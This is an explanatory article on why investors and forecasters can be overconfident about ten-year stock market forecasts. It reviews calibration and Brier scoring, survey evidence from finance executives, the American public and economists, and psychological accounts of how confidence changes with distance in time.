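# Overconfidence in ten-year forecasts: why investors can feel surer about the distant future, and how to correct for it

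## Confidence, accuracy and forecast horizon

A ten-year forecast is a prediction about a decade from now, such as the level of a stock index, the profits of a company or the price of a house. Anyone who saves for retirement in shares relies on one, even if they never write it down. Many investors say they cannot tell what the market will do next year, yet say they are sure it will be higher in ten years.

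In a January 1962 letter to his partners, excerpted in Morningstar's *5 Key Investing Themes From Warren Buffett's Early Letters*, the investor Warren Buffett wrote that he did not have "the faintest idea" about the next year or two. But he thought they could be "quite sure" about the mix of years over the next ten: a few with gains of 20% or 25%, a few with losses of about that size, and most in between. He had no idea what order they would come in.

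That claim concerns only the spread of single-year returns, not where the market will end up. Nobody can predict the next coin toss, but a hundred tosses will almost certainly produce between 35 and 65 heads. Confidence about a decade can be reasonable in the same way if the forecaster knows a stable feature of the process and the yearly surprises mostly cancel out.

The more common claim, that the market will be well up in ten years, needs more than that. The surprises may add up instead of cancelling out, and the long-run average return may differ from what the investor expects. According to Fortune's *Warren Buffett Turns Out to Be More Prescient About Stocks Than Politics* (2016), the Dow Jones index of large American companies ended 1964 at 874 and 1981 at 875. Those figures leave out dividends, but an investor who was sure in 1964 that the index would rise a lot would have seen it gain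 one point in seventeen years. A single bad stretch does not prove that the investor was wrong to be confident. Judging that requires expressing the confidence in numbers and comparing it with results.

### Putting confidence into numbers

The *horizon* of a forecast is the time between making it and the date its outcome becomes known. A *probability forecast* states how likely an event is as a number, such as an 80% chance that an index will be higher in ten years than it is today.

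For a quantity, the equivalent is a range. A forecaster giving an *80% range* names a low and a high value and expects the outcome to fall between them eight times in ten. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey asked American finance executives for a stock market return so low that there was only a 1-in-10 chance of a worse one, and for a return so high that there was only a 1-in-10 chance of a better one. Each pair of answers formed an 80% range, and the executives' ranges were much too narrow.

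*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 80% of the things they call 80% likely happen. Suppose an investor makes ten forecasts, each at 90%, and six come true. A well-calibrated investor would expect about nine to come true. Bad luck could explain the difference, but if the ten events were independent and each really had a 90% chance, six or fewer would come true in only about one in eighty sets of ten forecasts.

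Treating investment forecasts as independent is a large assumption. Ten forecasts that ten shares will rise over the same decade are close to a single forecast about the market, because one crash can make several of them wrong. Nobody can measure calibration from a single forecast, since an investor who was 90% sure of a gain and then made a loss may have been right to say 90%.

### Overprecision, optimism and rank

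*The Trouble With Overconfidence*, by Moore and Healy, distinguishes three errors that psychologists have studied as overconfidence. *Overestimation* is thinking that one has done better than one has, as when a student believes he got five quiz answers out of ten right but got three. *Overplacement* is thinking that one ranks higher than one does, as when a student guesses that she got the best score in her class but half the others beat her. *Overprecision* is being too sure that one's answer is accurate. When researchers ask people for a range that they are 90% sure contains some fact, such as the length of the Nile, the right answer falls within the range less than half the time.

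Overprecision, which means giving ranges that are too narrow or probabilities that are too extreme, is the error that matters most for judging a forecast. An investor who thinks she picks shares better than her neighbours may be overplacing herself, but we can't infer from this how sure she is about the market.

The closest equivalent of overestimation in a market forecast is *optimism*, which means expecting too high an average outcome. Ben-David and colleagues distinguish optimistic executives from overprecise ones, who make the spread around the average too small. Either bias can occur without the other. For example, an investor who expects 2% a year and is 80% sure the return will be between 1% and 3% may well be both too pessimistic and too precise.

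The probability of a gain combines an investor's expected return with their uncertainty about it. Suppose one investor expects an annualised return of 4% over ten years, with an 80% range from 1% to 7%, and another expects 8%, with a range from 2% to 14%. If both assume a normal distribution, both put the chance of a positive return at about 96%, so that probability alone does not distinguish their forecasts. Moore and Healy found the same problem in quiz research. Someone who is too sure they correctly answered whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone is both overestimating their performance and being overprecise, and no analysis of that one item can separate the two errors. If a forecast gives a middle value and a range, a reader can check each separately.

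Professional economists' forecasts show overprecision with little optimism. The Survey of Professional Forecasters, now run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, has collected economists' quarterly forecasts for the United States since 1968. A University of California, Berkeley study of 16,559 of these forecasts found that the economists were 53% confident on average and correct 23% of the time, according to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024). When they claimed complete certainty, they were right about two-thirds of the time. The study found little evidence of optimism, according to Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024).

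How sure people feel is different from how wide a range they give. According to Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, people know that they lack knowledge but do not know how to work that into the probabilities they give. So a person can feel quite unsure and still offer a range that is far too narrow. Krueger and Heck, in *The End of Overconfidence*, call overprecision the least intuitive kind of overconfidence, because people do not usually talk in ranges. An investor who says she has "no idea" about next year but is "sure" about the next ten is describing her feelings, and if pressed for numbers she may give sensible ranges for both periods or for neither.

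### Scoring a probability

The usual way to score a probability forecast is the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

A lower Brier score means a more accurate forecast. If an investor gives a 90% chance of a gain, the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the gain comes and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Saying 50% every time always scores 0.25, which makes 0.25 a useful mark to beat. An investor whose ten forecasts at 90% came true six times has six scores of 0.01 and four of 0.81, for an average of 0.33, which is worse than saying 50% every time.

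Exaggerating confidence worsens a forecaster's expected Brier score, where lower is better. A forecaster who correctly believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70% and 0.25 by saying 90%.

The score depends on two abilities, which the table shows separately using the same ten events, six of which happen. "Calibration error" is the squared gap between the probability the forecaster stated and how often events given that probability happened, averaged over the ten forecasts.

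| Forecast for the ten events | Calibration error | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for every event | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 50% for every event | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 60% for every event | 0 | 0.24 |
| 80% for five events, of which four happen; 40% for the other five, of which two happen | 0 | 0.20 |

The forecaster who says 60% each time is perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about any particular event, because 60% is the *base rate*, how often an outcome has occurred among comparable cases. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) give the example of a weather forecaster who predicts a 50% chance of rain every morning in a city where half the days are wet. The forecaster in the last row is equally well calibrated and can also tell more likely events from less likely ones. Statisticians call that ability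 *resolution*, and here it accounts for the whole 0.04 difference between 0.24 and 0.20.

The general rule is

Brier score = calibration error + base-rate uncertainty − resolution

where base-rate uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus itself, in this case 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The forecaster has no influence over that term. It is largest when an event happens half the time and vanishes when the event always or never happens.

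*The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) breaks down the errors in economists' forecasts of consumer price inflation, using the Philadelphia survey from 1991 to 2019. Systematic error was close to zero at every horizon up to four quarters, but from one quarter ahead onwards the forecasts were only about as good as quoting the long-run average. These were single-number forecasts, so the result shows little consistent lean up or down but does not show whether the economists' ranges were wide enough.

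### When poor accuracy becomes overconfidence

Forecasts normally become less accurate as the horizon lengthens. A forecaster whose confidence falls to match can stay perfectly calibrated, so lower accuracy alone is not a sign of overconfidence.

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored predictions from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. Across 42 such questions, the event had happened in one case after five years and in five cases after 25. A forecaster who knew those two frequencies in advance and quoted them for every country would have been perfectly calibrated at both horizons. Their average Brier score would still have worsened from about 0.02 to about 0.10, because base-rate uncertainty grows as a rare event becomes less rare.

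The actual forecasters' errors also grew with the horizon, but their calibration error over all three horizons together was tiny, at 0.002 for specialists and 0.003 for the rest. The specialists stood out for their resolution, which was 0.046 against 0.023. The evidence is thin, as Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge. Only 47 forecasters took part, they answered quickly on a scale with steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers, including those on a second topic, national borders, were zero. Pooling the horizons could also hide errors in opposite directions at 5 and 25 years.

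Shorter forecasts show more clearly how confidence and accuracy move together. In a three-year tournament sponsored by a US government research agency, Moore and colleagues collected almost half a million forecasts on 344 questions about world events. The forecasters were 65.4% sure on average and right 63.3% of the time. Both figures rose at about the same rate as a question's closing date approached, so forecasters were less accurate and also less sure when the date was further away.

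The boldest forecasts were the exceptions. Those made with complete certainty came true only 84% of the time, and very confident forecasts did worst when people made them early in a question's life. Conditions were also easier than those investors face, because questions stayed open for 114 days on average and forecasters soon saw their scores.

The gap between confidence and accuracy can be much wider when horizons are longer and there is less feedback. Moore and colleagues cite Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, whose long-term forecasts in their own fields showed more than 20 percentage points of overconfidence, compared with about 3 points for short-term forecasts outside their fields. Because the forecasts differed in both horizon and expertise, the comparison cannot show how much of the extra overconfidence was due to the horizon.

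The Philadelphia survey allows a better test because its economists give probabilities for the same quantity at several horizons. Marco Del Negro of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, in Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), divided the squared errors of their forecasts from 1982 to 2022 by the variance implied by their own probabilities. A ratio of one means they judged their uncertainty correctly. For forecasts one to two years ahead, the ratio was two to four for both output growth and inflation. For forecasts less than a year ahead, it fell below one, so the economists were more accurate than they thought.

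A ratio of four means that errors were typically twice as large as the forecasters allowed for. If the errors follow a bell curve, a nominal 80% range would then contain the outcome about 48% of the time, compared with about 64% for a ratio of two. The margins of error are wide, however. For output growth, the overconfidence is statistically clear only beyond six quarters, and for inflation, a ratio of one is within the margin of error at every horizon.

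Clements (2012), in *Subjective and Ex Post Forecast Uncertainty*, had found much the same pattern in surveys from 1981 to 2010. In the last quarter of a year, economists allowed for an error of about one percentage point either way in that year's output growth, when half a point would have been enough. More than a year ahead, they allowed for too little error, though for inflation their stated uncertainty was closer to the actual errors. Their stated uncertainty grew with the horizon, but not by enough, so the same people were underconfident about the near future and overconfident about the far one. Del Negro and Clements both looked no further than two years ahead, so their results don't show how far the pattern carries over to ten-year forecasts.

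Some probabilities should rise with the forecast horizon. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that an event with a 1% chance of happening each year, independently of other years, has a 63% chance of happening at least once in a century. Similarly, if shares gain value on average, the chance of a gain can be higher over ten years than over one. It is therefore not in itself a mistake for an investor to put the chance of a gain at 65% for next year and 85% for the decade. It would be a mistake to say 85% if such decades end in a gain only 70% of the time, or to give a range for the index's level in ten years that is no wider than the range for next year.

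## What investors say about one year and ten years

Researchers have to ask the same people about both one year and ten years to learn whether confidence grows with the horizon. Two long-running American surveys did this, one with company finance executives and the other with a cross-section of the public. The executives were close to certain of a gain over ten years, while the typical member of the public put the chance at about 50%.

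### Finance executives' ranges

Duke University polls 2,000 to 3,000 senior finance executives each quarter, and 5% to 8% reply. Ben-David and colleagues used the 40 surveys from June 2001 to March 2011, which produced about 13,000 forecasts at each horizon. The executives forecast the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and "the average annual S&P 500 return" over the next ten years. The ten-year figure is in effect an *annualised return*, the steady yearly rate that would produce the whole period's gain (the *cumulative return*).

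| | Next year | Next ten years, annualised |
|---|---|---|
| Average low end of the 80% range | −2.7% | 2.2% |
| Average expected return | 5.8% | 7.5% |
| Average high end of the 80% range | 11.8% | 11.6% |
| Average width of the range | 14.5 points | 9.4 points |
| Width of the middle 80% of actual returns, 1950–2011 | 42.2 points | 12.4 points |
| Executives whose range was wider than the historical one | 3.4% | 18.0% |

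The executives' ten-year ranges are narrower than their one-year ranges but less overprecise. A range for an annualised ten-year return should be narrower than a range for a single year, because good and bad years partly cancel out. The historical range shrinks from 42.2 percentage points for one year to 12.4 for ten, whereas the executives' range shrank only from 14.5 to 9.4. Their one-year range was about a third as wide as the historical one, and their ten-year range about three-quarters as wide.

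The executives were also less sure about the decade than their own one-year answers implied. If each year's return is independent of the others, averaging ten of them divides the spread by the square root of ten, about 3.2. Someone who gives a 14.5-point range for one year should then give about 4.6 points for the annualised return over ten. The executives' ten-year ranges averaged twice that. Ben-David and colleagues adjust for this by converting both answers into an implied *volatility*, the standard deviation of yearly returns. The one-year ranges imply a volatility of 5.5% and the ten-year ranges 11.2%, compared with about 14% historically, so they describe the long-term ranges as wider.

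One possible reason is that executives allow for *parameter uncertainty*, meaning they don't know the true long-run average return. Ben-David and colleagues found that the ten-year ranges were wider, relative to the one-year ranges, in quarters when executives disagreed more about long-run returns. This evidence is indirect, because executives can disagree with one another even if each feels sure of their own forecast.

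Only 36% of the executives' 80% ranges for the one-year return contained the actual return. The return fell below the range in 31% of cases and above it in 33%. Too much optimism would have put most of the misses below the range, so this looks like overprecision. Even in the calm markets of 2003 to 2006, only 59% of the ranges contained the return. When expected volatility was above its median, the executives widened their ranges, but only 23% contained the return.

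The ten-year ranges reacted much less to turbulent markets. A typical rise in the VIX, an index of expected volatility calculated from option prices, went with a one-year range about 2.2 points wider and a ten-year range only about 0.6 points wider. *Expectations of Equity Risk Premia, Volatility and Asymmetry*, by Graham and Harvey, found a similar contrast in the executives' central forecasts, using the first of these surveys, from 2000 and 2001. The return they expected from shares above that of government bonds varied a lot from quarter to quarter for one year ahead, but was stable for ten years ahead. A steady forecast may reflect confidence, or just a habit of repeating the same long-run figure.

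Poor arithmetic does not seem to explain the narrow ranges. In one survey, Ben-David and colleagues asked executives how many years it would take to turn $1 into $1 million by doubling it every year. The answer is 20, and 54% said between 19 and 21. Executives whose answers were further off did not give noticeably narrower ranges. Experience did not help either, as executives over 50 gave narrower ten-year ranges than younger ones. The few with doctorates gave even narrower ones. At one year, neither age nor education made a clear difference. Only about 400 to 800 executives answered these questions, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

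The same executives also made forecasts about their own companies that were too precise. In 2007 they gave 80% ranges for the return on the investments their companies were making that year. The ranges implied a standard deviation of about 5%, but returns on invested capital at listed companies had varied with a standard deviation of 36.5% in earlier years. Executives who gave narrow ranges for the stock market tended to give narrow ranges for their own projects too.

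### How the ten-year ranges turned out

Ben-David and colleagues compared the ten-year ranges with past returns rather than actual outcomes, because most of the forecast decades hadn't ended when they published in 2013. This benchmark is weak because the 62 years from 1950 to 2011 contain only six decades that don't overlap, even though they measured ten-year returns starting in every month. One unusual decade could shift the 12.4-point figure considerably.

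The forecasts from that period can now be checked. *The Equity Risk Premium in 2018* (Graham and Harvey, 2018) lists the average ten-year forecast from every survey between June 2000 and December 2017, along with the average worst-in-ten and best-in-ten figures from 2002 onwards. It does not score them, but the index's returns are public, so a rough score is easy to work out for the 13 year-end surveys from 2002 to 2014.

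Over the ten calendar years following each of the first six surveys (2002 to 2007), the S&P 500 returned about 7% to 8.5% a year with dividends, which was within the executives' average range. Over the ten years following each of the next seven surveys (2008 to 2014), it returned about 12% to 16.5% a year, which was above their average best-in-ten figure. The average range included the actual return in 6 of 13 cases, compared with the 10 or so expected if the executives were well calibrated. They may have been forecasting the index without dividends, which would raise the count to 8.

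In every miss, the actual return was above the executives' range. Their average expected return in those seven surveys was between 5.5% and 7.4%, which was too low, and their ranges were too narrow to cover the error. Earlier they had been too optimistic. Their highest average forecast, 10.45% a year, came in June 2000, just before a decade in which the index lost money even with dividends.

This score is only weak evidence of overprecision. The 13 outcomes overlap heavily and cover just 22 years, enough for only two separate decades. An average range can also hide large differences between executives, some of whom gave ranges wide enough to include 13% a year.

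The published averages also depend on which answers Graham and Harvey discarded. They dropped anyone who forecast a negative annualised return for the decade, which raises the average forecast. They also dropped anyone whose range extended exactly one percentage point either side of their forecast, which they regarded as lazy. This removes some of the narrowest ranges, so the raw answers were probably more overprecise than the published ones.

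Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues report in *The Persistence of Miscalibration* that the executives widen their ranges after missing a one-year forecast, but not by enough. People who make ten-year forecasts have to wait a decade for the same feedback.

### The American public's probabilities

The American Life Panel, run by the research organisation RAND, pays a representative group of Americans to answer repeated surveys. From November 2008 to January 2016, 61 rounds included questions about shares. In *Long-term Beliefs and Financial Choices*, Sias, Starks and Turtle (2024) analysed the answers of 3,866 people, who took part in 23 rounds on average. About 55% of them owned shares, directly or through a retirement account.

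Unlike Duke's respondents, who had given ranges, panel members gave probabilities. They estimated the "percent chance" that mutual fund shares invested in blue-chip stocks (those of large, established companies) would be worth more in a year than they were that day. They also estimated the chance of a rise of more than 20% and the chance of a fall of more than 20%. In 29 of the rounds, they also answered all three questions for ten years ahead. In the other rounds, the only ten-year question was whether the shares would be worth more.

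| | Median answer, one year | Historical frequency, one year | Median answer, ten years | Historical frequency, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any gain | 50% | 75% | 51% | 96% |
| Gain of more than 20% | 20% | 33% | 45% | 93% |
| Fall of more than 20% | 20% | 6% | 15% | 1% |

The historical figures cover the American market from 1926 to 2020, and the ten-year ones again come from overlapping decades, but the gap is too large to be explained by the choice of period. The typical person thought shares were barely more likely to rise over ten years than over one. The average answer, which is more sensitive to extreme views, rose from 43% for one year to 56% for ten. A quarter of the answers put the ten-year chance at 80% or higher, so a sizeable minority did expect better odds over a longer period. But 91% of the ten-year answers were below the historical frequency.

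Some investors who gave answers near 50% may have meant that they had no idea, rather than giving a probability, since people sometimes use "fifty-fifty" that way. If so, they were unsure about the decade, which also conflicts with the idea that investors feel sure about the next ten years.

### From probabilities to a spread

Sias and colleagues used each person's two answers about moves of more than 20% to work out how uncertain that person was. They assumed that each person's beliefs about the continuously compounded return followed a bell curve. Only one such curve fits each pair of answers, and it gives the person's expected return and standard deviation.

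Suppose someone gave the median answers for ten years, a 45% chance of a gain above 20% and a 15% chance of a fall of more than 20%. The fitted curve has a median cumulative gain of about 15% and an 80% range from a loss of about 27% to a gain of about 80%. The same method with the historical average and standard deviation gives a range from a gain of about 43% to one of about 380%. The two ranges overlap, but the person's is centred far too low. The forecast is too pessimistic, and widening the range would only partly make up for that.

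The spread people gave for ten-year returns was also too small. For one year, the median person's answers implied a standard deviation of 22%, slightly above the historical 20%. For the cumulative return over ten years, they implied 29%, well below the historical 47%. The typical person therefore treated the ten-year return as only about 1.3 times as uncertain as the one-year return, although historically it was about 2.4 times as uncertain. At ten years, 71% of the usable answers implied too little uncertainty, compared with 44% at one year.

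Only 69% of the one-year answers and 62% of the ten-year answers could be converted into spreads in this way. Sias and colleagues describe the rest as inconsistent with the laws of probability. Some were, such as answers whose chances of a large gain and a large fall added up to more than 100%. But the method also excludes anyone who gave a zero chance of either, because no bell curve gives an event zero probability. A person who thinks shares cannot fall by more than 20% over ten years has not contradicted themselves, and such falls occurred in only about 1% of past decades. The inferred spreads therefore omit some of the people who were surest about the decade.

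The wording and format of the questions can also change how overprecise people appear. The panel used the same 20% thresholds at both horizons, although a 20% move is large for one year and small for ten. People who gave similar answers because the questions sounded similar would appear to see little extra uncertainty at the longer horizon. An earlier version of the study, Sias, Starks and Turtle (2023), in *Long-Term Beliefs*, shows the effect of format. When asked directly, fewer than 9% of people said there was no chance of a fall of more than 20% in the next year. The panel also asked some people to spread 20 balls over six bands of possible one-year returns, with each ball standing for a 5% chance, and 84% put none in the band for a fall of more than 20%.

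### Long-term beliefs and owning shares

Sias and colleagues found that the panel's ten-year answers were related to what people did with their money, and more closely than the one-year answers were, so the ten-year answers were not pure noise. To compare the two, they measured each in standard deviations, so that a difference of a given size was equally unusual at either horizon.

When the researchers considered both beliefs together, a one-step higher expected return over ten years went with having 6.8 percentage points more of one's financial wealth in shares. A one-step higher expected return for next year went with only 0.7 points more, which was not clearly different from zero. The chance of owning any shares was 10.9 points higher for each step up in the ten-year belief and 2.2 points higher for each step up in the one-year belief. The ten-year belief still mattered more after the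 researchers allowed for income, education, age, sex, race and health, though its effect on ownership fell to 6 points. The 2023 version reports nearly identical results for ownership in a separate survey of Americans aged 50 and over.

For a given view of the risks, investors should put more money into shares when they expect higher returns. A standard economic model predicts how much more, and one-year beliefs account for only about 7% of the predicted effect. Ten-year beliefs account for about 67%, or 29% among people who already own shares. The results do not establish that beliefs led to the investments, since owning shares may itself make people more optimistic about the next decade.

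Sias and colleagues treat a one-year forecast as a person's usual view of yearly returns plus a temporary reaction to the news. A ten-year forecast is ten times the usual view plus ten years of such reactions, which partly cancel out. Ten-year forecasts would vary ten times as much as one-year forecasts if people differed only in their usual views, and about 3.2 times as much if they differed only in independent reactions to the news. The actual figure was 2.7, so temporary reactions seem to cause much of the disagreement about the coming year.

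Wealthier investors show the same pattern. Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues surveyed clients of the fund company Vanguard. Sias and colleagues calculate from the survey that one-year forecasts varied 1.6 times as much between clients as forecasts of the yearly average over ten years. Investors can agree more about the next ten years without each being surer of their own forecast.

Sias and colleagues suggest that long-term beliefs matter more because people "may be more confident about predicting long-term market returns". Investors who distrust their forecast for next year will act on their usual view, which the ten-year answer captures better. Two other explanations don't depend on a difference in confidence. One is that the one-year answers contain more error, which the researchers think unlikely because the questions were nearly identical. The other is that investors seldom trade and plan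 to hold for many years, so they sensibly give the next year little weight.

The researchers tested the second rival explanation by comparing income groups, reasoning that higher earners face fewer obstacles to trading. Long-term beliefs mattered more than short-term ones in both groups, and they take this as support for their own explanation. But income is a crude measure of obstacles to trading, and a high earner can plan to hold shares for decades as easily as anyone else. The panel members were not asked how sure they were of either forecast, so the idea that they were more confident about the long-term one remains a hypothesis here.

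Other results in the same study suggest that the long-run views were not very firm. Among people who owned shares, 89% changed at least one of their three ten-year probabilities between one full survey and the next, an average of 93 days later, compared with 90% for the one-year probabilities. Some of these changes will be careless answering, but people with settled views about the decade would presumably give steadier answers about it than about the next twelve months.

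In the 2023 version, Sias and colleagues also report that after the market had fallen, people became gloomier about the next year but more hopeful about the next ten. An investor who says this after a crash may be expecting a higher return over the decade than over the next year, without being surer of either forecast. By contrast, Amromin and Sharpe (2005), in *From the Horse's Mouth*, found that households in the Michigan consumer survey appeared to base even their long-term expectations on past returns, expecting more after good years.

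### Investors who think shares always win

Vanguard found much stronger convictions when it asked directly about holding shares for a long time. In May and June 2009, it surveyed 3,012 Americans aged 21 to 79 who had at least $5,000 in long-term savings or investments. According to PLANADVISER's *Equity Investors Gloss Over Market Risk*, 31% said shares "always" do better than safer investments if held long enough, and 42% said they "generally" do. About a fifth considered shares risky no matter how long they are held.

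Taken literally, "always" means a probability of 100%. It was a remarkable claim to make in the spring of 2009, shortly after a crash had wiped out years of gains. The claim sets no horizon, so nobody can score it. If shares lag behind for ten years, a believer can reply that ten years was not long enough. The claim is also relative, since shares can rise over a decade and still return less than safer investments.

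The people who said "always" were more likely to hold 60% or more of their portfolio in shares. During the 2008–2009 downturn, they were more likely to sell all their shares, but also more likely to buy more as prices fell. The buying fits with being sure of the long run, while the selling suggests that some of them lost that certainty during the downturn.

The Vanguard sample consisted of savers and investors, whereas nearly half of the American Life Panel owned no shares. This probably explains part of the difference in their answers. The wording of the questions probably explains some of it too, since it is easier to agree with a familiar saying about the long run than to give a numerical estimate.

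In a later survey, Vanguard's clients gave a 72% probability to a one-year return between −10% and 30%, a band 40 points wide (Vanguard, 2020). Executives in Duke's survey had given an 80% probability to a range averaging 14.5 points. The surveys took place in different years and used different formats, but on these figures the finance professionals were much surer about the next year than Vanguard's clients were.

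Newer experiments have asked people how confident they feel, but about much shorter periods. In *Confidence, Overconfidence, and Exposure in Financial Market Decisions* (Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2026), 402 Americans forecast how 25 large companies' shares would move over the next week. For each share, participants picked one of five bands and could see how often the price had landed in each over the past 100 weeks. More confident people chose the extreme bands more often, though they had no good reason to think those bands more likely. Confidence predicted these choices better than overconfidence did. The study links confidence to bolder forecasts, but only at a one-week horizon. It also cites a 2016 study by Kinari, which found that stock forecasters' overconfidence depends on the horizon.

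### Whose confidence rises with the horizon

Comparing each group's answers with the historical record puts the two surveys on a common scale. The executives gave no probability of a gain, but a bell curve fitted to their average answers implies one.

| | Chance of a gain, one year | Chance of a gain, ten years | Spread as a share of the historical spread, one year | Spread as a share of the historical spread, ten years |
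|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance executives (average) | 85% | 98% | 34% | 76% |
| American public (median) | 50% | 51% | 112% | 61% |
| Historical record | 75% | 96% | 100% | 100% |

The executives come closest to the investor who can't predict next year but is sure about the decade. The probability they give to a gain is 13 points higher over ten years than over one, which brings it to near certainty, and the low end of their average ten-year range is above zero. Most of that increase is justified, because the historical frequency of gains rises by even more. They are most overprecise over one year, the horizon at which investors usually admit they can't predict the market.

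The public's answers show the opposite pattern on both measures. The typical person put the chance of a gain near 50% at both horizons, and so did not become surer that shares would rise. The spread is slightly too wide at one year and clearly too narrow at ten. Del Negro and Clements found a similar pattern among professional economists, whose stated uncertainty also grew too slowly with the horizon. The evidence from the public is weaker because it assumes a bell curve, uses thresholds that suit one year better than ten, and leaves out more than a third of the ten-year answers.

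Finance executives put a higher probability on a gain over ten years than over one, and in 2009 roughly a third of American investors treated it as certain that shares do better in the long run. Neither result shows that people in general become more overconfident as the horizon lengthens. There is even less evidence about how sure people feel, because neither Duke's survey nor the American Life Panel asked them how sure they felt about both the next year and the next ten.

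## Why distant outcomes can feel more certain

Researchers have suggested five reasons why people might feel surer about a distant outcome than a near one, or stay hopeful about it for longer. Confidence tends to fall as an event gets close. People think about distant events in simpler terms. After bad news, they can shift their hopes to a later date. They can mistake recent news for a lasting change. And when an outcome is years away, they may never find out that they were wrong.

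Economists have tested whether investors and professional forecasters shift their hopes further into the future and misread news. The evidence that confidence falls as an event approaches, and that people think more simply about distant events, comes mostly from students, so applying it to a ten-year investment is an inference. The claim that missing feedback keeps investors sure about the next decade is also an inference.

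### Confidence before an exam

Gilovich, Kerr and Medvec (1993), in *The effect of temporal perspective on subjective confidence*, found that students expected better exam marks when asked on the first day of class than when asked on exam day. Some of that drop may be sensible, because by exam day students know how much they have studied. Later experiments looked for other causes.

One possible cause is that people get nervous before a task and mistake the feeling for doubt, as Savitsky, Medvec and colleagues (1998) suspected in *What, Me Worry?*. In two experiments, they encouraged some participants to blame their arousal on "subliminal noise". Those participants were more confident in their ability than people who had no such explanation, which would not be expected if arousal were only a result of low confidence.

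Confidence also depends on what people imagine. Sanna (1999), in *Mental Simulations, Affect, and Subjective Confidence*, found that students were less confident about a midterm on exam day than on the first day of class, three and a half weeks earlier. Students who imagined more ways things could be better, or who were in a worse mood, were less confident. Other students, who had to imagine such improvements a month before their exam, felt no more confident than students on exam day. Putting people in a bad mood before laboratory tasks also removed the extra confidence they felt when a task was further away.

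Sanna and Schwarz, in *Integrating Temporal Biases* (2004), tested this more closely by asking 227 psychology students to rate their chances of doing well on an exam, some 28 days ahead and others a few minutes before it. On an 11-point scale, students who simply gave a rating averaged 8.2 at 28 days and 7.0 just before the exam. Students who first listed three ways they might fail averaged only 6.9 at 28 days, about the same as those who simply gave a rating just before the exam. Listing three ways to succeed just before the exam raised the average to 8.2, the same as the simple rating at 28 days.

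Longer lists had the opposite effect. Students who had to think of twelve ways to succeed averaged 7.0 at 28 days, about the same as those who had listed three ways to fail. They found it hard to think of so many and apparently took this as a sign that success was unlikely.

In these studies, confidence mostly meant expecting to do well, which is closer to optimism than to overprecision. Sanna and Schwarz averaged each student's predicted result with ratings of how likely success was, and did not ask for a range. Distance made the students more hopeful, but without ranges we can't tell whether it made their forecasts too narrow.

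Nerves probably matter little for a ten-year investment, since the investor does not have to perform when the result arrives. The habit of picturing success and overlooking failure could more easily carry over to investors. Risks to next year's returns are in the news every day, but an investor who pictures the next decade as a rising line on a chart may never have thought about how the line could fall.

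None of these students forecast an investment return. The closest case is a salary study that Sanna and Schwarz cite, in which final-year college students gave more modest estimates of their first salary than students in earlier years did. Those forecasts involved money and a horizon of years, but they were about the students' own prospects.

### Thinking about the future in outline

Construal level theory is a more general explanation. A construal is the way a person mentally represents an event. Trope and Liberman argue in *Temporal Construal* (2003) that people picture distant events through a few general features and near events through concrete details. A person might think of the same act as "helping another person" when it is a year away and as giving a dollar to a homeless person on the subway late at night when it is today.

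Trope and Liberman use this difference to explain overconfidence. People usually know less about the distant future, so they should be less confident in predicting it. But small details often make people doubt a prediction, and people imagine distant events without them. They may therefore feel as sure about a distant event as a near one, or surer, while being less accurate. Trope and Liberman suggest that leaving out details is a habit. Details normally become available only as an event approaches, so people learn to think about distant events in outline, and keep doing so even when they have the same information about near and distant events.

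In an experiment that illustrates the effect, students in Tel Aviv read an essay in favour of Israel's withdrawal from Lebanon. Some believed that the writer had chosen the position freely, and others that the writer had followed instructions to argue for it. They then estimated how likely the writer was to express the same view in other situations, either the next day or a year later. Students who knew about the instructions gave more moderate estimates for the next day, but estimates for a year later were high whether or not the writer had had a choice. The evidence was the same for both periods, but the students ignored its main weakness when predicting behaviour a year away.

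*Predicting the near and distant future* (Nussbaum, Liberman and Trope, 2006) reports four studies that tested confidence directly. In one, participants used a theory to predict the results of psychology experiments, and were more confident when the experiments were further in the future. In the other three, participants predicted their own test scores. For distant tests, they relied on how much they thought they knew about the subject and disregarded the question format, such as multiple choice or open-ended.

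Of these tasks, predicting an experiment from a theory is the most like making a ten-year investment forecast, because an investor who reasons that populations grow, companies innovate and shares therefore rise is also predicting from a theory. When asked about next year, the same investor may think of interest rates, an election and a high share price.

In another experiment, people bid for the right to play gambles with matched average payoffs. They bid most for a high chance of a small prize when they would play the same day, but most for a low chance of a large prize when they would play two months later. The delay led people to give less weight to probability and more to the size of the prize. If this also holds over years, a company that might become enormous could look more attractive than its odds justify, even if the investor feels no surer that it will succeed.

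People also tend to be more positive and more confident when predicting their own distant future. *My fair future self* (Stephan, Sedikides and colleagues, 2015) found this in a comparison with near-future predictions, and found that people based the distant ones more on their good qualities than their bad ones.

### From exams to share prices

The main objection to this explanation of investors' confidence is that the studies mostly cover weeks or months and people's own performance. Ten years is about 130 times as long as the 28 days in Sanna and Schwarz's experiment, and the effect may not keep growing for that long. A student can also study harder for a distant exam, whereas an investor cannot make the market rise. Part of this objection does not apply to the predictions about the essay writer and about psychology experiments, because the participants had no control over the outcome.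 The results on people's own performance may be more relevant to investors who pick shares and think of it as a skill.

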